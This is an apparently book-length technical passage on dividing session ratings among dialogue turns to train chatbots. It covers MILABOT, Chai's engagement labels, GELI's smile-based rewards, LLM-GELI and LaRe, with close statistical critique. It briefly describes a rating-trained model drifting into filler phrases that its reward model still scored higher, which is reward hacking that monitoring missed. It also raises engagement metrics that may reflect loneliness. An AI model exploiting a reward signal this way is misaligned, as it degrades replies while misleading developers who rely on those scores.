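MILABOT users could avoid rating a conversation by stopping the application. The team left unrated conversations out of the training data and warned that this biased the reward model considerably. Users who gave no score had probably found the socialbot very poor, or had wanted something it couldn't do, such as play a game. The team compared the problem to that of medical studies in which some patients' outcomes remain unknown.

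When dissatisfied users are less likely to leave ratings, a worse agent can get a higher average. Suppose 100 people talk to agent A. Fifty are satisfied and would give it a 4, and fifty are dissatisfied and would give it a 2, so its true average is 3. If 40 of the satisfied users but only 20 of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the average of the ratings is (40 × 4 + 20 × 2)/60 = 3.33. Agent B treats the satisfied users equally well but annoys the other fifty so much that they would give it a 1, and only five of them stay to rate it. Its true average is 2.5, but its ratings average (40 × 4 + 5 × 1)/45 = 3.67.

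Assigning users to agents at random does not prevent this, because the agents influence who leaves a rating. The MILABOT team acknowledged that its live tests had the same weakness. The missing ratings also harm training, because rated conversations underrepresent the replies that drive people away, which a reward model most needs to learn about. Better credit assignment cannot recover those replies from unrated conversations, which have no rating to divide among their turns.

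The team suggested having outsiders rate all the conversations. This would supply the missing ratings, although outsiders' ratings differ from users' own. A statistical alternative is to give more weight to rated conversations that resemble unrated ones. This works only if the recorded features explain why some users don't leave ratings. If the angriest users never leave one, there are no ratings from them to weight more heavily.

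### Chai Research

A user who leaves without giving a score still provides some information by leaving. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, used this as its main source of labels. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, a conversation of ten replies yields eight 1s followed by two 0s.

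This rule also turns a session outcome into turn rewards, but the outcome is the length of the conversation, and only the last K replies are labelled bad. Many conversations end for reasons unrelated to the replies, such as the user having to catch a train. Even a flawless conversation ends eventually, so its last K replies are labelled bad too. The rule relies on the reward model to average over millions of conversations and find the kinds of reply after which people leave unusually often. The researchers tried K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best, but the paper prints "X%" where the size of the improvement should be.

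The chatbot, a language model with 6 billion parameters, wrote four replies each time without being retrained, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. Picking the best of four can make a reply at most four times as likely, which limits how far the chatbot's behaviour can shift. Other users talked to the same chatbot without the reward model. The tests show that the labels can be used to pick out replies that keep people talking, but not what would happen if the chatbot were trained hard on the same rewards.

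The researchers compared these labels with two others. One marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a new version. The other used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested after 5% of replies. Because the stars rated single replies rather than sessions, they don't test ways of dividing a session rating among replies, but they do allow a comparison between what users say about a reply and what they do after it.

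| What the reward model learned to predict | Change in mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +50.87% ± 1.65 |
| The user does not ask for a new version | +20.59% ± 1.48 |
| At least two stars | +8.70% ± 2.54 |
| At least three stars | +9.81% ± 2.57 |
| Four stars | +1.24% ± 2.47 |

If users are equally likely to leave after every reply, a 51% increase in conversation length means the probability of leaving fell by about a third, which is a large effect for a method that only chooses among four replies.

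The star thresholds may have given different results because the first two star models learned to recognise the rare bad replies, while the third also had to separate good replies from very good ones. About 84% of ratings were four stars, and fewer than 5% were one or two. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding the best.

The gap between stars and continuation is harder to interpret. The first two models in the table learned from 12 million replies each. The paper gives no number for the star models, but the app had asked for stars after only one reply in twenty. In another of the paper's experiments, ten times as much data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain. At that rate, having a twentieth of the data would lower the gain by about 15 points, which is only part of the difference, though the shortage was worse if many users ignored the request.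 The measure of success also favours the continuation label, since a model that predicts whether people will keep talking should be good at making conversations longer. Longer conversations are weak evidence of more satisfied users, because session ratings barely rose with length in the Alexa socialbot data of Choi and colleagues.

A further test followed new users for 30 days and counted how many were still using the app. With the continuation label, conversations were 23.6% longer and retention on day 30 was 12.1% higher than without a reward model. With the label for new versions, conversations were only 3.6% longer, but retention was 24.7% higher. Requiring both conditions made conversations 16.8% longer and retention 30.3% higher. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the continuation label was clearly worse for retention than the label for new versions,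 even though it lengthened conversations more. Retention is closer to what the company wants, but people may return to an app out of habit or loneliness as well as because the conversations were good, and users were not asked why they returned.

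## GELI and the listener's facial expressions

In a video call, the listener's face provides some evidence about every turn. GELI (global explicit and local implicit feedback) uses this evidence to help divide a session rating among its turns. In *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, the published version of the preprint cited at the start, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used GELI to train a language model. They also trained one on rewards derived from the session ratings alone, and people judged its replies to be worse than those of the model before training.

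### Half an hour with a stranger

The ratings come from the CANDOR corpus, a set of 1,656 video conversations that Reece, Cooney and colleagues recorded between January and November 2020 (*The CANDOR corpus*, 2023). They paid people in the United States about $15 to talk to a stranger for at least 25 minutes, as if the two had just met at a social event. The conversations averaged about half an hour, and 1,456 people took part.

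Afterwards, participants filled in a long survey. Lee and colleagues used one question from it, which asked how positive or negative the person had felt overall during the conversation. On a scale up to 100, only 2.2% of the ratings were below 50, and about 46% were 80 or higher. No agent took part in these conversations, so the researchers treated one speaker as the agent and the other as the user.

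The number of turns depends partly on how the transcript is divided. Reece and colleagues found an average of 441 turns per conversation with an algorithm that starts a new turn at every interjection, and 159 with one that keeps more of a speaker's words together. Lee and colleagues used the second division, so in a conversation of average length, a session rating of 80 gives each turn an average share of 0.50. With the first division, the average share would have been 0.18.

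### A loss with two terms

GELI has four steps:

1. Run a classifier on the video of the listener, and label each turn 1 if the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a reward model that reads only the text. Its rewards should add up to the session rating and also match the labels from the video.
3. Let a language model write replies to recorded conversations, and score each reply with the reward model.
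4. Update the language model with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

If g_t is the label for turn t, the reward model minimises

λ · mean over sessions of (R − Σ_t r_t)² + (1 − λ) · mean over turns of (g_t − r_t)²,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is additive decomposition, which Lee and colleagues compute from random samples of turns, as in randomized return decomposition. The second favours rewards that are high where the listener smiled.

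The smile term helps to choose among the countless divisions that fit the ratings equally well. Of all the divisions that add up to R, the one closest to the labels is

r_t = g_t + (R − Σ_t g_t)/T.

Suppose a session of 160 turns is rated 80 and the listener smiles at 64 of them. Counting one point per smile leaves 16 points, which adds 0.1 to every turn. Turns with a smile then get 1.1 and the others 0.1. The actual reward model cannot separate them this sharply, because it has to predict from the words which turns would make a listener smile. But it can also score a reply that no one has heard yet.

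GELI's two terms are compatible only because of the scales involved. A rating near 80 for a session of 160 turns requires an average reward of about 0.5 per turn, which is close to the share of listeners' expressions that the classifier labelled as happy, about 40%. On a five-point scale, a rating of 4 would require an average of only 0.025, so the two terms would push the rewards toward different values and a developer would have to rescale one of them.

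Lee and colleagues call the smile term a form of reward shaping and cite Ng and colleagues, who proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the added reward is a change in a potential. The smile labels are not changes in a potential, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The reward model was BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, already fine-tuned to summarise conversations. The researchers added new layers and trained them on 500 conversations, keeping 50 for testing. They then used another 600 conversations to train Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by adding a small set of weights and adjusting only those.

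This last step was single-turn optimisation, in which each reply received its own reward and the recorded conversation did not continue from it. But the rewards were shares of a rating, so an agent trained this way may learn not to ask useful questions, as in the rail-pass example.

### Predicting the session rating

Lee and colleagues compared several reward models on the 50 test conversations. In this table, the share of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error from always predicting the average. The last column gives the average reward for turns when the listener looked happy, minus the average for the other turns.

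| Reward model | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Difference with a smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average | 245.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Randomized return decomposition | 172.2 | 30% | 0.007 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | −16% | 0.003 |
| IRCR | 394.0 | −61% | 0.008 |
| Smiles only | 1,546.2 | −530% | 0.256 |
| Sentiment of the words only | 825.3 | −236% | 0.010 |
| GELI | 176.9 | 28% | 0.063 |

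Randomized return decomposition reduced the typical error from 15.7 to 13.1 points out of 100. With 50 sessions, the true share of variance explained could plausibly range from about 10% to 50%. Adding the smiles made the fit slightly worse. In a repeat with three test sets of 50 conversations each, the average error was 160 for randomized return decomposition and 190 for GELI.

RUDDER and IRCR predicted the ratings less accurately than a model that always predicts the average, but their negative percentages may overstate how poorly they did. Their rewards averaged about 0.41 and 0.38 per turn, compared with 0.46 for that model, and over 160 turns these gaps add up to about 8 and 13 points. Lowering every reward by the same amount increases the error but doesn't change which reply gets the highest reward. The smile-only model's percentage may be misleading for the same reason, since the model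 never learned from the ratings and its totals needn't be on their scale.

The researchers did not train a language model on the rewards from RUDDER or IRCR, so their result for rating-only training applies only to randomized return decomposition.

### Why every turn got nearly the same reward

A reward model can predict 30% of the variation in ratings without identifying the good turns. This requires its predicted session totals to have a standard deviation of about 8.6 points, or only 0.05 per turn in a 160-turn session. If the model detects that a conversation is cheerful, it can predict the higher rating by adding 0.05 to the reward for every turn.

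Additive decomposition encourages this solution. When the predicted total is too low, the slope of the squared error with respect to any one reward is

−2(R − Σ_t r_t).

This is the same for every turn in the session, so training pushes all the rewards up equally. The model can learn to treat two kinds of reply differently only if they occur at different rates in sessions with different ratings. It was trained on 500 sessions with roughly 80,000 turns, and most of the sessions had good ratings.

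Randomized return decomposition also penalises uneven rewards. With 160 turns and samples of 32, the penalty works out to 644 times the variance of the rewards within a session. If a model assigned 1 to the 40% of turns with a smile and 0 to the rest, the variance would be 0.24 and the penalty about 155, more than twice the 73 points by which the method improved on predicting the average. Flatter rewards would therefore have a lower loss, even if the uneven ones were correct.

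But the penalty is not the whole explanation. The researchers also tried samples of 160 turns, which remove the penalty for a session of average length. The difference between turns with and without a smile was still only 0.008, and the error rose to 188.

Ren and colleagues had warned that when session labels are much scarcer than steps, some rewards can fit the session totals but be of little use for training. They intended the variance penalty to address this, and it helped in their robot tasks. For a simulated robot that has to keep running, fairly even rewards can still favour staying upright and moving. But a dialogue agent has to choose between replies to the same message, and a reward that hardly differs between them gives it little basis for choosing.

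The smile labels supply the missing variation because there is one for every turn instead of one for every session. Lee and colleagues report that the variance of the rewards rose from 0.023 with ratings alone to 0.078 with GELI. If these are variances, the standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.28, so the rating-only rewards were less uniform than the paper's phrase "little variability" suggests. The rewards in the paper's GELI sample lie within 0.06 of the average, which would fit better if 0.023 and 0.078 were standard deviations.

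GELI's larger smile difference is some evidence that it gave higher rewards to better-received turns, but the comparison pools all the test conversations. Some people smile throughout a call, while others hardly smile at all. A model that gave higher rewards to every turn in conversations with frequent smiles would also give higher average rewards to turns with a smile, even if it couldn't identify which remarks caused them.

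### Judging single replies

To compare the trained models, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers. They read part of a recorded conversation, then six possible replies in random order. Five replies came from versions of Llama-2, and the sixth was what the person in the recording had said. For each of eight questions, such as whether they would want to talk to this chatbot again, the crowdworkers could select as many replies as they liked. Each version was judged on three sets of 100 excerpts.

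The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion. The untrained version had not learned from any of these rewards.

| Source of the reply | Would use again | Positive feelings | Emotional connection | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 17.3 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama-2, untrained | 28.0 | 26.7 | 30.7 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Ratings only | 11.3 | 16.3 | 21.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
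| Sentiment only | 22.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Smiles only | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| GELI | 41.7 | 44.3 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |

Training on ratings alone made the model worse on all eight questions. The share of replies after which judges would use the chatbot again fell by 16.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if we treat the 300 judgments as independent. The reward model used in this training had the lowest error in the previous table, so a developer who chose reward models by how well they predicted session ratings would have picked it over GELI's.

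GELI raised the same share by 13.7 points, with a margin of about 8. It also did better than the untrained model on the questions about positive feelings, connection, social understanding, interest and willingness to continue talking. The differences on whether replies were specific and sensible were too small to matter. The model trained on smiles alone scored lower than the untrained model on five of the eight questions, and the model trained on sentiment alone scored lower on six.

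The judges often disagreed. When a second person judged 100 of the samples, the two gave the same answer 61% of the time on average, and 59% of the time on whether they would use the chatbot again. Judges selected about 24% of the replies for that question. Two people who each selected 24% at random would agree 63% of the time, so if agreement was counted reply by reply, it was no better than chance on this question. But random disagreement does not favour any one model. It mostly makes the differences between models look smaller, and it is unlikely to produce gaps this large over 300 judgments.

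Judges would want to talk again after only 17.3% of the recorded people's replies, although more than three quarters of the conversations in the corpus earned ratings of 70 or more. Many of these replies are just a "yeah" or "mhm". Such words let the other person go on with a story. Reece and colleagues estimate that listeners say them about 1,000 times per hour and describe them as essential for showing understanding. But a judge who sees one on its own, beside a full sentence from a language model, has little reason to select it. The judges' questions therefore measure something different from the session rating that GELI was meant to improve.

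### What the models learned to say

The effect of rating-only training is obvious in the roughly one dozen sets of replies that Lee and colleagues include in their preprint's appendix. The model fills its answers with "totally", "absolutely" and "for sure", and adds stage directions about nervous laughter. When a user explains that a daughter brings her cat home from college, it answers that this is "totally not a pet situation". In another conversation, it takes over the part of a speaker who has just described being born in Holland and growing up in several American states, and it adds only "Totally like for real though."

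If a reward model gives almost the same score to everything, the KL penalty should keep the policy close to where it started, unless the scores are normalised. Lee and colleagues normalise them to a common scale, so small differences can affect the policy as much as large ones. If the differences between replies are mostly noise, PPO will find whatever wording the noise happens to favour. This would explain the repeated "totally", but the researchers did not test it, for instance by training without normalisation or with random rewards.

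The GELI reward model's scores did not reflect the damage. Replies from the untrained model averaged 0.493, and those from the model trained on ratings alone averaged 0.507. Only the model trained with GELI scored higher, at 0.542, yet the judges would have been least willing to use the ratings-only model again. A developer who relied on these scores to monitor training would have seen an improvement.

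The smile-only model often produces a few friendly words or describes a gesture, such as nodding or chuckling. The sentiment-only model mostly replies with "sure", "okay" or "yeah". GELI's model writes longer replies that usually respond to what the user said. In one sample it agrees that it's interesting to see how neighbourhoods change over time, and in another it replies that it is glad to have lived in so many places. It also repeats itself, as in a reply about grocery deliveries that makes the same point twice in nearly the same words.

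Some of GELI's advantage may therefore come from its longer replies. A longer reply has more room to be interesting or warm, and the judges did not go through half an hour of them, which might have become tiring. Lee and colleagues do not compare replies of similar length, so we can't tell how much of the 13.7 points would remain if length were held constant.

### Results on SODA

The researchers also had the same trained models continue about 100 conversations from SODA, a collection of short social dialogues written by GPT-3.5. SODA conversations average 7.6 turns, compared with 159 in CANDOR. Here, the sixth reply came from GPT-3.5 instead of a person.

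| Source of the reply | Would use again | Positive feelings | Interesting | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama-2, untrained | 66.0 | 70.0 | 55.1 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Ratings only | 30.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| Sentiment only | 68.0 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Smiles only | 51.0 | 57.1 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| GELI | 70.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

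Rating-only training did even more damage here. Judges considered fewer than half of the replies sensible, compared with 90% for the untrained model. The odd speech was evidently not limited to the rambling telephone style of the CANDOR transcripts. Smile-only training also lowered all eight scores.

GELI's advantage nearly disappeared. It scored higher than the untrained model on seven questions, but six of the differences were between 1 and 5 points. With about 100 judgments per model, 4 points is about four replies. Even if GELI had won all four and lost no others, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Lee and colleagues mark all seven advantages as statistically significant, including the 1-point one. Only the 12-point gain on the interest question is large enough to suggest a real improvement, and the paper's conclusion that the method generalises across datasets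 rests mainly on that gain.

### What a smile reveals

GELI relies on listeners smiling at remarks that improve the conversation for them. Lee and colleagues checked this by showing annotators only the text and asking whether the speaker's next remark would make the listener feel positive. The annotators said yes for 61% of the remarks at which the listener had looked happy and 52% of the others, a difference of about 9 points with a reported spread of 5, so the words and the smiles are only weakly related.

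This check compares smiles with outsiders' judgments of the text. The paper does not report whether sessions with more smiles received higher ratings, although both the ratings and the video were available. Comparing them would test more directly whether smiles belong in the decomposition.

Reece and colleagues did find a relation between people's smiles and how their partners rated them as conversationalists. People rated in the top quarter looked happy while listening more often than those in the bottom quarter. The model's estimated probability of a happy expression was 3.5 percentage points higher for the top quarter, mainly because of the men. People evidently like partners who smile at them. This doesn't show that people smile when they like what their partner says, as GELI assumes, because someone who smiles out of politeness can be a popular listener without enjoying the conversation.

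A knowing smile between friends can also send a message without reflecting any particular emotion, according to Scientific American's *Expressive Faces Make People More Likable*. People may smile at a joke but not at a useful, serious answer. In the dinner conversation, the man might smile at a compliment and frown with concentration at the recipe, even though the recipe helps him more. A reward model that learned from his face would then score the compliment higher, unless the session ratings provided enough evidence to correct it.

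The labels contain errors too. Both research groups used classifiers trained on AffectNet, a collection of facial images labelled with emotions. Reece and colleagues warn that their classifier had not been adapted to video calls, and that the people who labelled the AffectNet images often disagreed.

Measuring the sentiment of the words requires no camera, but sentiment was a weaker signal in the tests on CANDOR. The reward model based on it hardly distinguished turns with a smile from those without. On SODA, though, training on sentiment alone left the model about as good as before, while training on smiles alone made it worse. Neither signal alone consistently improved the model, so the case for using them depends on what they add to the session ratings.

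### One training run and no new conversations

Rating-only training lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by 16.7 points from a baseline of 28.0%, and smile-only training lowered it by 2 points. If the effects added up, combining them would give 28.0 − 16.7 − 2.0 = 9.3%, but GELI, which combines them, reached 41.7%. An interaction is plausible because the ratings fix the overall level of the rewards and the smiles make them differ between turns. But one lucky training run and one unlucky one could also produce this result.

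Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of limited computing resources. The paper describes the standard deviations of its scores, such as 41.7 ± 7.0 for GELI, as the spread across three seeds. With only one trained model of each kind, this spread reflects variation in the samples and the judges. It doesn't include the variation between training runs, which can be large with PPO. The repeat tests of the reward models likewise measure how their errors vary between sets of conversations. They don't measure the language models trained with those reward models.

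The comparison also lacks a shuffled-credit control, in which the same turn rewards are reassigned to random turns. For GELI, this could mean matching each session's smiles to the wrong remarks and retraining. If the resulting model did just as well, the benefit would come from something other than the listener's reactions, perhaps the greater spread of the rewards. *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment*, which also uses CANDOR, makes a comparable check by shuffling the turns of each conversation and recalculating its measure, to confirm that the pattern depends on turn order.

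Repeating the training and adding this control would still leave the main question open, because the judges only saw how the models would continue someone else's conversation. The rating that GELI divides came from people who had talked for half an hour. No one talked to any of the trained models, or answered the survey question about positive feelings after doing so. The evaluation therefore could not capture effects that develop over a conversation, such as the benefit of a good question asked ten turns earlier or the annoyance of repeated enthusiastic replies.

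## Asking a language model to divide the rating

GELI depends on a hand-written rule that counts a smile as 1 and every other expression as 0. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaces this rule with a language model, which is asked to divide the rating among the remarks. The method, LLM-GELI, relies on the model's existing knowledge of conversation to identify which remarks contributed to the rating.

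### One rating in, 160 scores out

LLM-GELI has four steps:

1. Give o3-mini, a reasoning model made by OpenAI, the transcript of a conversation and its session rating.
2. Instruct it to assign every utterance a positive, negative or zero score, so that the scores add up to the rating.
3. Train a small reward model to predict these scores from the text.
4. Train Llama-2 on the reward model's scores with PPO, as in GELI.

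The researchers did not train o3-mini. They again used BART as the small reward model, training it on 360 CANDOR conversations and keeping 40 more for testing. They took the contexts for training Llama-2 from another 600 conversations.

The reward model therefore gets a separate target for each of roughly 160 turns, instead of one number per session. o3-mini can distinguish the turns of a conversation even if no other session contains similar ones. It also reads the whole conversation, so it can credit an early question for an answer that proved useful much later. The small reward model has to score a reply before anyone has responded to it, so it can only learn how much credit such replies usually get.

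The weak point is that the sum is the only thing that ties the scores to the person's rating. Suppose a student asks an agent to help her prepare for a job interview at a museum, and rates the session 7 out of 10. Both of these divisions satisfy the instruction:

| | Asks about the job | Lists general tips | Poses a practice question | Comments on her answer | Wishes her luck | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
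| First division | 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Second division | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The first division treats the tips as filler, while the second credits them because she used two of them when she answered the practice question. An agent would learn to avoid such lists if trained on the first division, and to write them if trained on the second. o3-mini's judgment determines four of the five scores, and the rating then fixes the fifth. In a CANDOR conversation, its judgment determines about 159 of 160.

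Lee and colleagues checked whether o3-mini's scores were at least consistent by having it divide the ratings of ten conversations twice. They classed each score as positive, as zero or negative, or as missing, and the classes matched on 89.1% of turns. But this measure ignores the size of the scores. The student's two divisions would match on four turns out of five, although they reward quite different behaviour. Agreement by chance could also be high. If 80% of the scores were positive and the rest were split evenly between the other two classes, two unrelated divisions would agree on 66% of turns.

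The researchers acknowledge that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the rewards significantly. They did not report testing this, for example by dividing the same ratings with several prompts and comparing the resulting agents.

### Gaze and pitch in words

In a second variant, software extracts 17 features of the speakers' behaviour, such as gaze, pitch and facial expression, from the recordings and turns them into short descriptions for o3-mini to read alongside the transcript. The reward model still reads only the words, so the extra features can affect the agent only by changing the scores that the reward model learns from.

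In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other has finished college. GELI and the text-only variant gave this question a neutral or slightly positive score, while the multimodal variant gave it a clearly negative one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the listener's face or voice may have revealed discomfort. Discomfort would justify a lower score in this conversation, but the reward model has no access to the listener's face or voice, so it can only learn that asking about college is bad or average the score out as noise over similar questions.

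### Results on CANDOR

The researchers again showed crowdworkers part of a conversation, this time with eight possible replies instead of six. They told the crowdworkers not to judge the replies by length alone. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion.

| Source of the reply | Would use again | Positive feelings | Interesting | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
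| Llama-2, untrained | 16.3 | 22.0 | 8.7 | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| Ratings only | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| GELI | 23.3 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20.0 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 21.3 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Both new variants did much better than training on ratings alone. Compared with the untrained model, the text-only variant raised willingness to use the chatbot again by 3.7 points and the multimodal one by 5. Lee and colleagues mark both gains as statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 300 judgments per model, and if these are independent, each gain has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than either gain. A test that accounted for every judge having seen all the replies might have a narrower margin. The gain in interest, 9 to 13 points, is clear with either margin.

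GELI still had the highest score for reuse, though its lead over the new variants was within the margin of error. The new variants were better at keeping the agent coherent. GELI lowered the share of sensible replies by 7 points, while both versions of LLM-GELI barely changed it. The multimodal variant was not clearly better than the text-only one on any of these questions, so there is little sign that the 17 features helped.

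In the new paper, the researchers seem to have had new judges assess the old model trained on ratings alone. The paper's samples include the same reply about a "pet situation" that this model gave in the first GELI study. The poor result is therefore probably not an independent replication. It confirms that people dislike the model's replies, but not that a second training run would go equally wrong. The spread of the scores in the new tables also comes from dividing the test set into three parts, not from training each model three times.

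### Results on SODA and emotional support

The same models also continued conversations from SODA, whose dialogues GPT-3.5 wrote, and from ESConv, where one person gives another emotional support.

| Source of the reply | SODA: use again | SODA: interesting | ESConv: use again | ESConv: positive feelings | ESConv: specific | ESConv: sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, untrained | 5.3 | 3.7 | 17.1 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
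| Ratings only | 1.3 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| GELI | 6.3 | 5.7 | 31.1 | 29.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 3.7 | 1.7 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 75.1 | 83.0 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 6.3 | 5.7 | 39.9 | 36.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |

On SODA, the text-only variant scored below the untrained model on five of nine questions, including reuse, interest and emotional connection. These differences are tiny, and so are the multimodal variant's gains. Its 1-point gain on reuse amounts to three judgments out of 300, yet the paper marks it as significant.

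We can learn little about any of the models from the SODA judgments. In Lee and colleagues' 2024 study, judges would use the untrained Llama-2 again after 66% of its SODA replies, compared with 5.3% here. The percentages for the eight possible replies add up to only 33, so in at least two thirds of cases the judge selected no reply. The instructions allowed this if every reply was bad. But for the questions about specific and sensible replies, judges marked the failures, so leaving them blank gives every model a perfect score. The sensible scores of 99% and reuse scores of 5% are about what mostly blank forms would produce.

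The effects on ESConv are larger in both directions. The multimodal variant raised reuse by 23 points, with a margin of about 12, and more than doubled the share of replies that judges thought would make the user feel positive. Warmth learned from small talk between strangers apparently carries over to emotional support. But the multimodal variant also lowered the share of sensible replies from 92% to 77%, which is a serious fault in an agent for people in distress. The text-only variant lowered it to 83%, and both made replies about 13 points less specific. GELI reached the same reuse score as the text-only variant without the drop in sensible replies.

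### An error that seems too small

The reward models' errors are surprisingly low. Always predicting the average rating gives a mean squared error of 245.5, and the best older method, randomized return decomposition, gives 172.2. The text-only variant's error is 25.0 and the multimodal variant's is 24.3. Taken at face value, these results mean that a small model that reads only the transcript explains about 90% of the variation in people's ratings. That would be a correlation of 0.95, whereas Bodigutla and colleagues reached 0.70 on Alexa dialogues even with experts' turn scores. The typical error would be 5 points out of 100, and people might not come that close to their own ratings if they rated the same conversation again a week later.

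The comparison may involve two different sets of conversations. The figures for the older methods match those in the 2024 study to three decimal places. The error from always predicting the average depends almost entirely on the ratings in the test set, so the 245.5 must come from the 2024 study's 50 test conversations. The new reward models had a test set of 40. If Lee and colleagues computed the new errors on those 40, the 90% figure comes from comparing errors on one set with the spread of ratings in another.

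This would not explain much of the difference, though. The published distribution of ratings implies a variance of roughly 175 for the whole corpus, and a model with an error of 25 would still explain 86% of that. For the explained share to fall to the 30% that randomized return decomposition achieved, the 40 test ratings would need a variance of only 36, or a standard deviation of 6 points. That is unlikely for a random sample from a corpus with a standard deviation of about 13. The paper's table lists all the errors in one column, which implies that they are on the same 100-point scale. An error of 25 would be much less impressive on a shorter scale.

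Two other explanations seem more likely. The errors may come from conversations in the reward model's training data, whose ratings it could have partly memorised. Or they may come from o3-mini's own scores. That model was given the rating and told to match it, so it would err only in adding up 160 numbers, and a typical error of 5 points is quite plausible. However, the paper defines the error in terms of the reward model's predictions, which counts against this second explanation. Publishing the predicted and actual ratings of the 40 test conversations would settle the question.

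Another comparison measured how much higher each reward model scored turns at which the listener looked happy. The difference was −0.001 for the text-only variant and 0.012 for the multimodal one, compared with 0.063 for GELI and 0.007 for ratings alone. Lee and colleagues describe 0.012 as approaching the models trained on local signals. It slightly exceeds the sentiment model's 0.010, but it is about a fifth of GELI's figure and a twentieth of the smile-only model's 0.256. Very little information about smiles reached the reward model, even when the prompt included descriptions of the listener's face.

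Turn rewards evidently don't have to follow the listener's smiles to be useful. The text-only variant was the least sensitive to smiles, yet judges preferred its agent by a wide margin to the one trained on ratings alone. Sensitivity to smiles is therefore a poor guide to whether training on the rewards will work.

### Whether the person's rating matters

o3-mini could have scored the replies without knowing the rating. LLM judges do this routinely, and an agent trained on such scores might be just as good. The gains on CANDOR therefore don't show that the method extracted anything from the people who rated the conversations.

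A simple model of the division shows how little the rating might contribute. Let q_t be the score that o3-mini would give turn t if it had no rating, and suppose it reaches the required sum by spreading the difference evenly:

r_t = q_t + (R − Σ_t q_t)/T.

The score of every turn in the session then shifts by the same amount, so the rating doesn't change how replies rank within a conversation. It can still weakly affect what the reward model learns from differences between conversations. With 160 turns, a reply in a conversation rated 90 scores about 0.2 higher than it would if the conversation were rated 60. If o3-mini's own scores differ by a point or more from one turn to the next, those differences will outweigh the rating's effect on the training data.

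The rating would matter more if it changed which turns o3-mini credits. Suppose the student had rated her session 2 instead of 7. o3-mini might then mark down the agent's comments on her answer as condescending and score the turns 1, −1, 3, −1 and 0. The rating would have corrected a judgment that o3-mini could not have corrected by itself. But if she gave a 2 because she was nervous about the interview, o3-mini would still have to subtract 5 points somewhere, and it might subtract them from a good reply. A capable language model can find a plausible fault in almost any reply, so a noisy rating could make its scores worse.

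To separate these possibilities, the researchers could have o3-mini score the same conversations without the rating, train a reward model and an agent in the same way, and have people compare the resulting agent with the original. A stricter control would keep the prompt unchanged but swap the ratings between conversations. If the agent trained with swapped ratings did as well as the original, the people's ratings would have contributed nothing. Lee and colleagues report neither control, though each of their training experiments took only about 19 hours on four graphics cards. They did train agents on smiles or sentiment instead of ratings, but these signals are much cruder than o3-mini's scores, which are based on the whole conversation.

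The control would also need conversations that the model had not seen in training. The researchers chose Llama-2 partly because newer Llama models might have been trained on CANDOR, which became public in March 2023. The same concern applies to o3-mini, which is newer still.

### LaRe

Experiments with simulated robots include a comparison close to the missing-rating control. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LaRe, which uses a language model to choose what to measure and uses the final score to decide how much each measurement counts.

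1. Describe the task and the available data to GPT-4o, and have it write a program that computes several factors at each step. For a robot that has to stand up, these include its height, its stability and how safely it moves its joints.
2. Have GPT-4o write five versions and combine them into a better one, then run the program on sample data and send back any error messages until it works.
3. Train a small network to turn the factors into a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the episode's return.
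4. Train the policy on these rewards.

The third step is additive decomposition with the factors as input, instead of the state and action. If φ(s_t, a_t) is the list of factors and f is the network, the loss is the average of (R − Σ_t f(φ(s_t, a_t)))². This gives the network fewer inputs. The standing robot's state has 376 dimensions, which GPT-4o's programs reduced to between five and six factors on average. Qu and colleagues prove that the regret bound from Efroni and colleagues then grows with the number of distinct factor values instead of the number of state-action combinations. The proof assumes that the factors contain everything the true reward depends on.

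Leaving out irrelevant factors can also prevent false credit. In an example from the paper, an agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, and a light switch is easier to reach. The agent often switches on the light in successful episodes, so ordinary regression rewards that action. A language model can use the task description to identify the light as irrelevant and omit it.

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe without each of its two sources of information. Without GPT-4o's factors, additive decomposition learned more slowly and ended with worse performance on the robot tasks. Without the returns, GPT-4o had to write the whole reward function, which also did consistently worse than LaRe. The researchers suggest that the language model can identify relevant factors but get the relationship between them wrong. In a task they invented so that GPT-4o could not have seen it, LaRe again beat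 the other methods of dividing the return.
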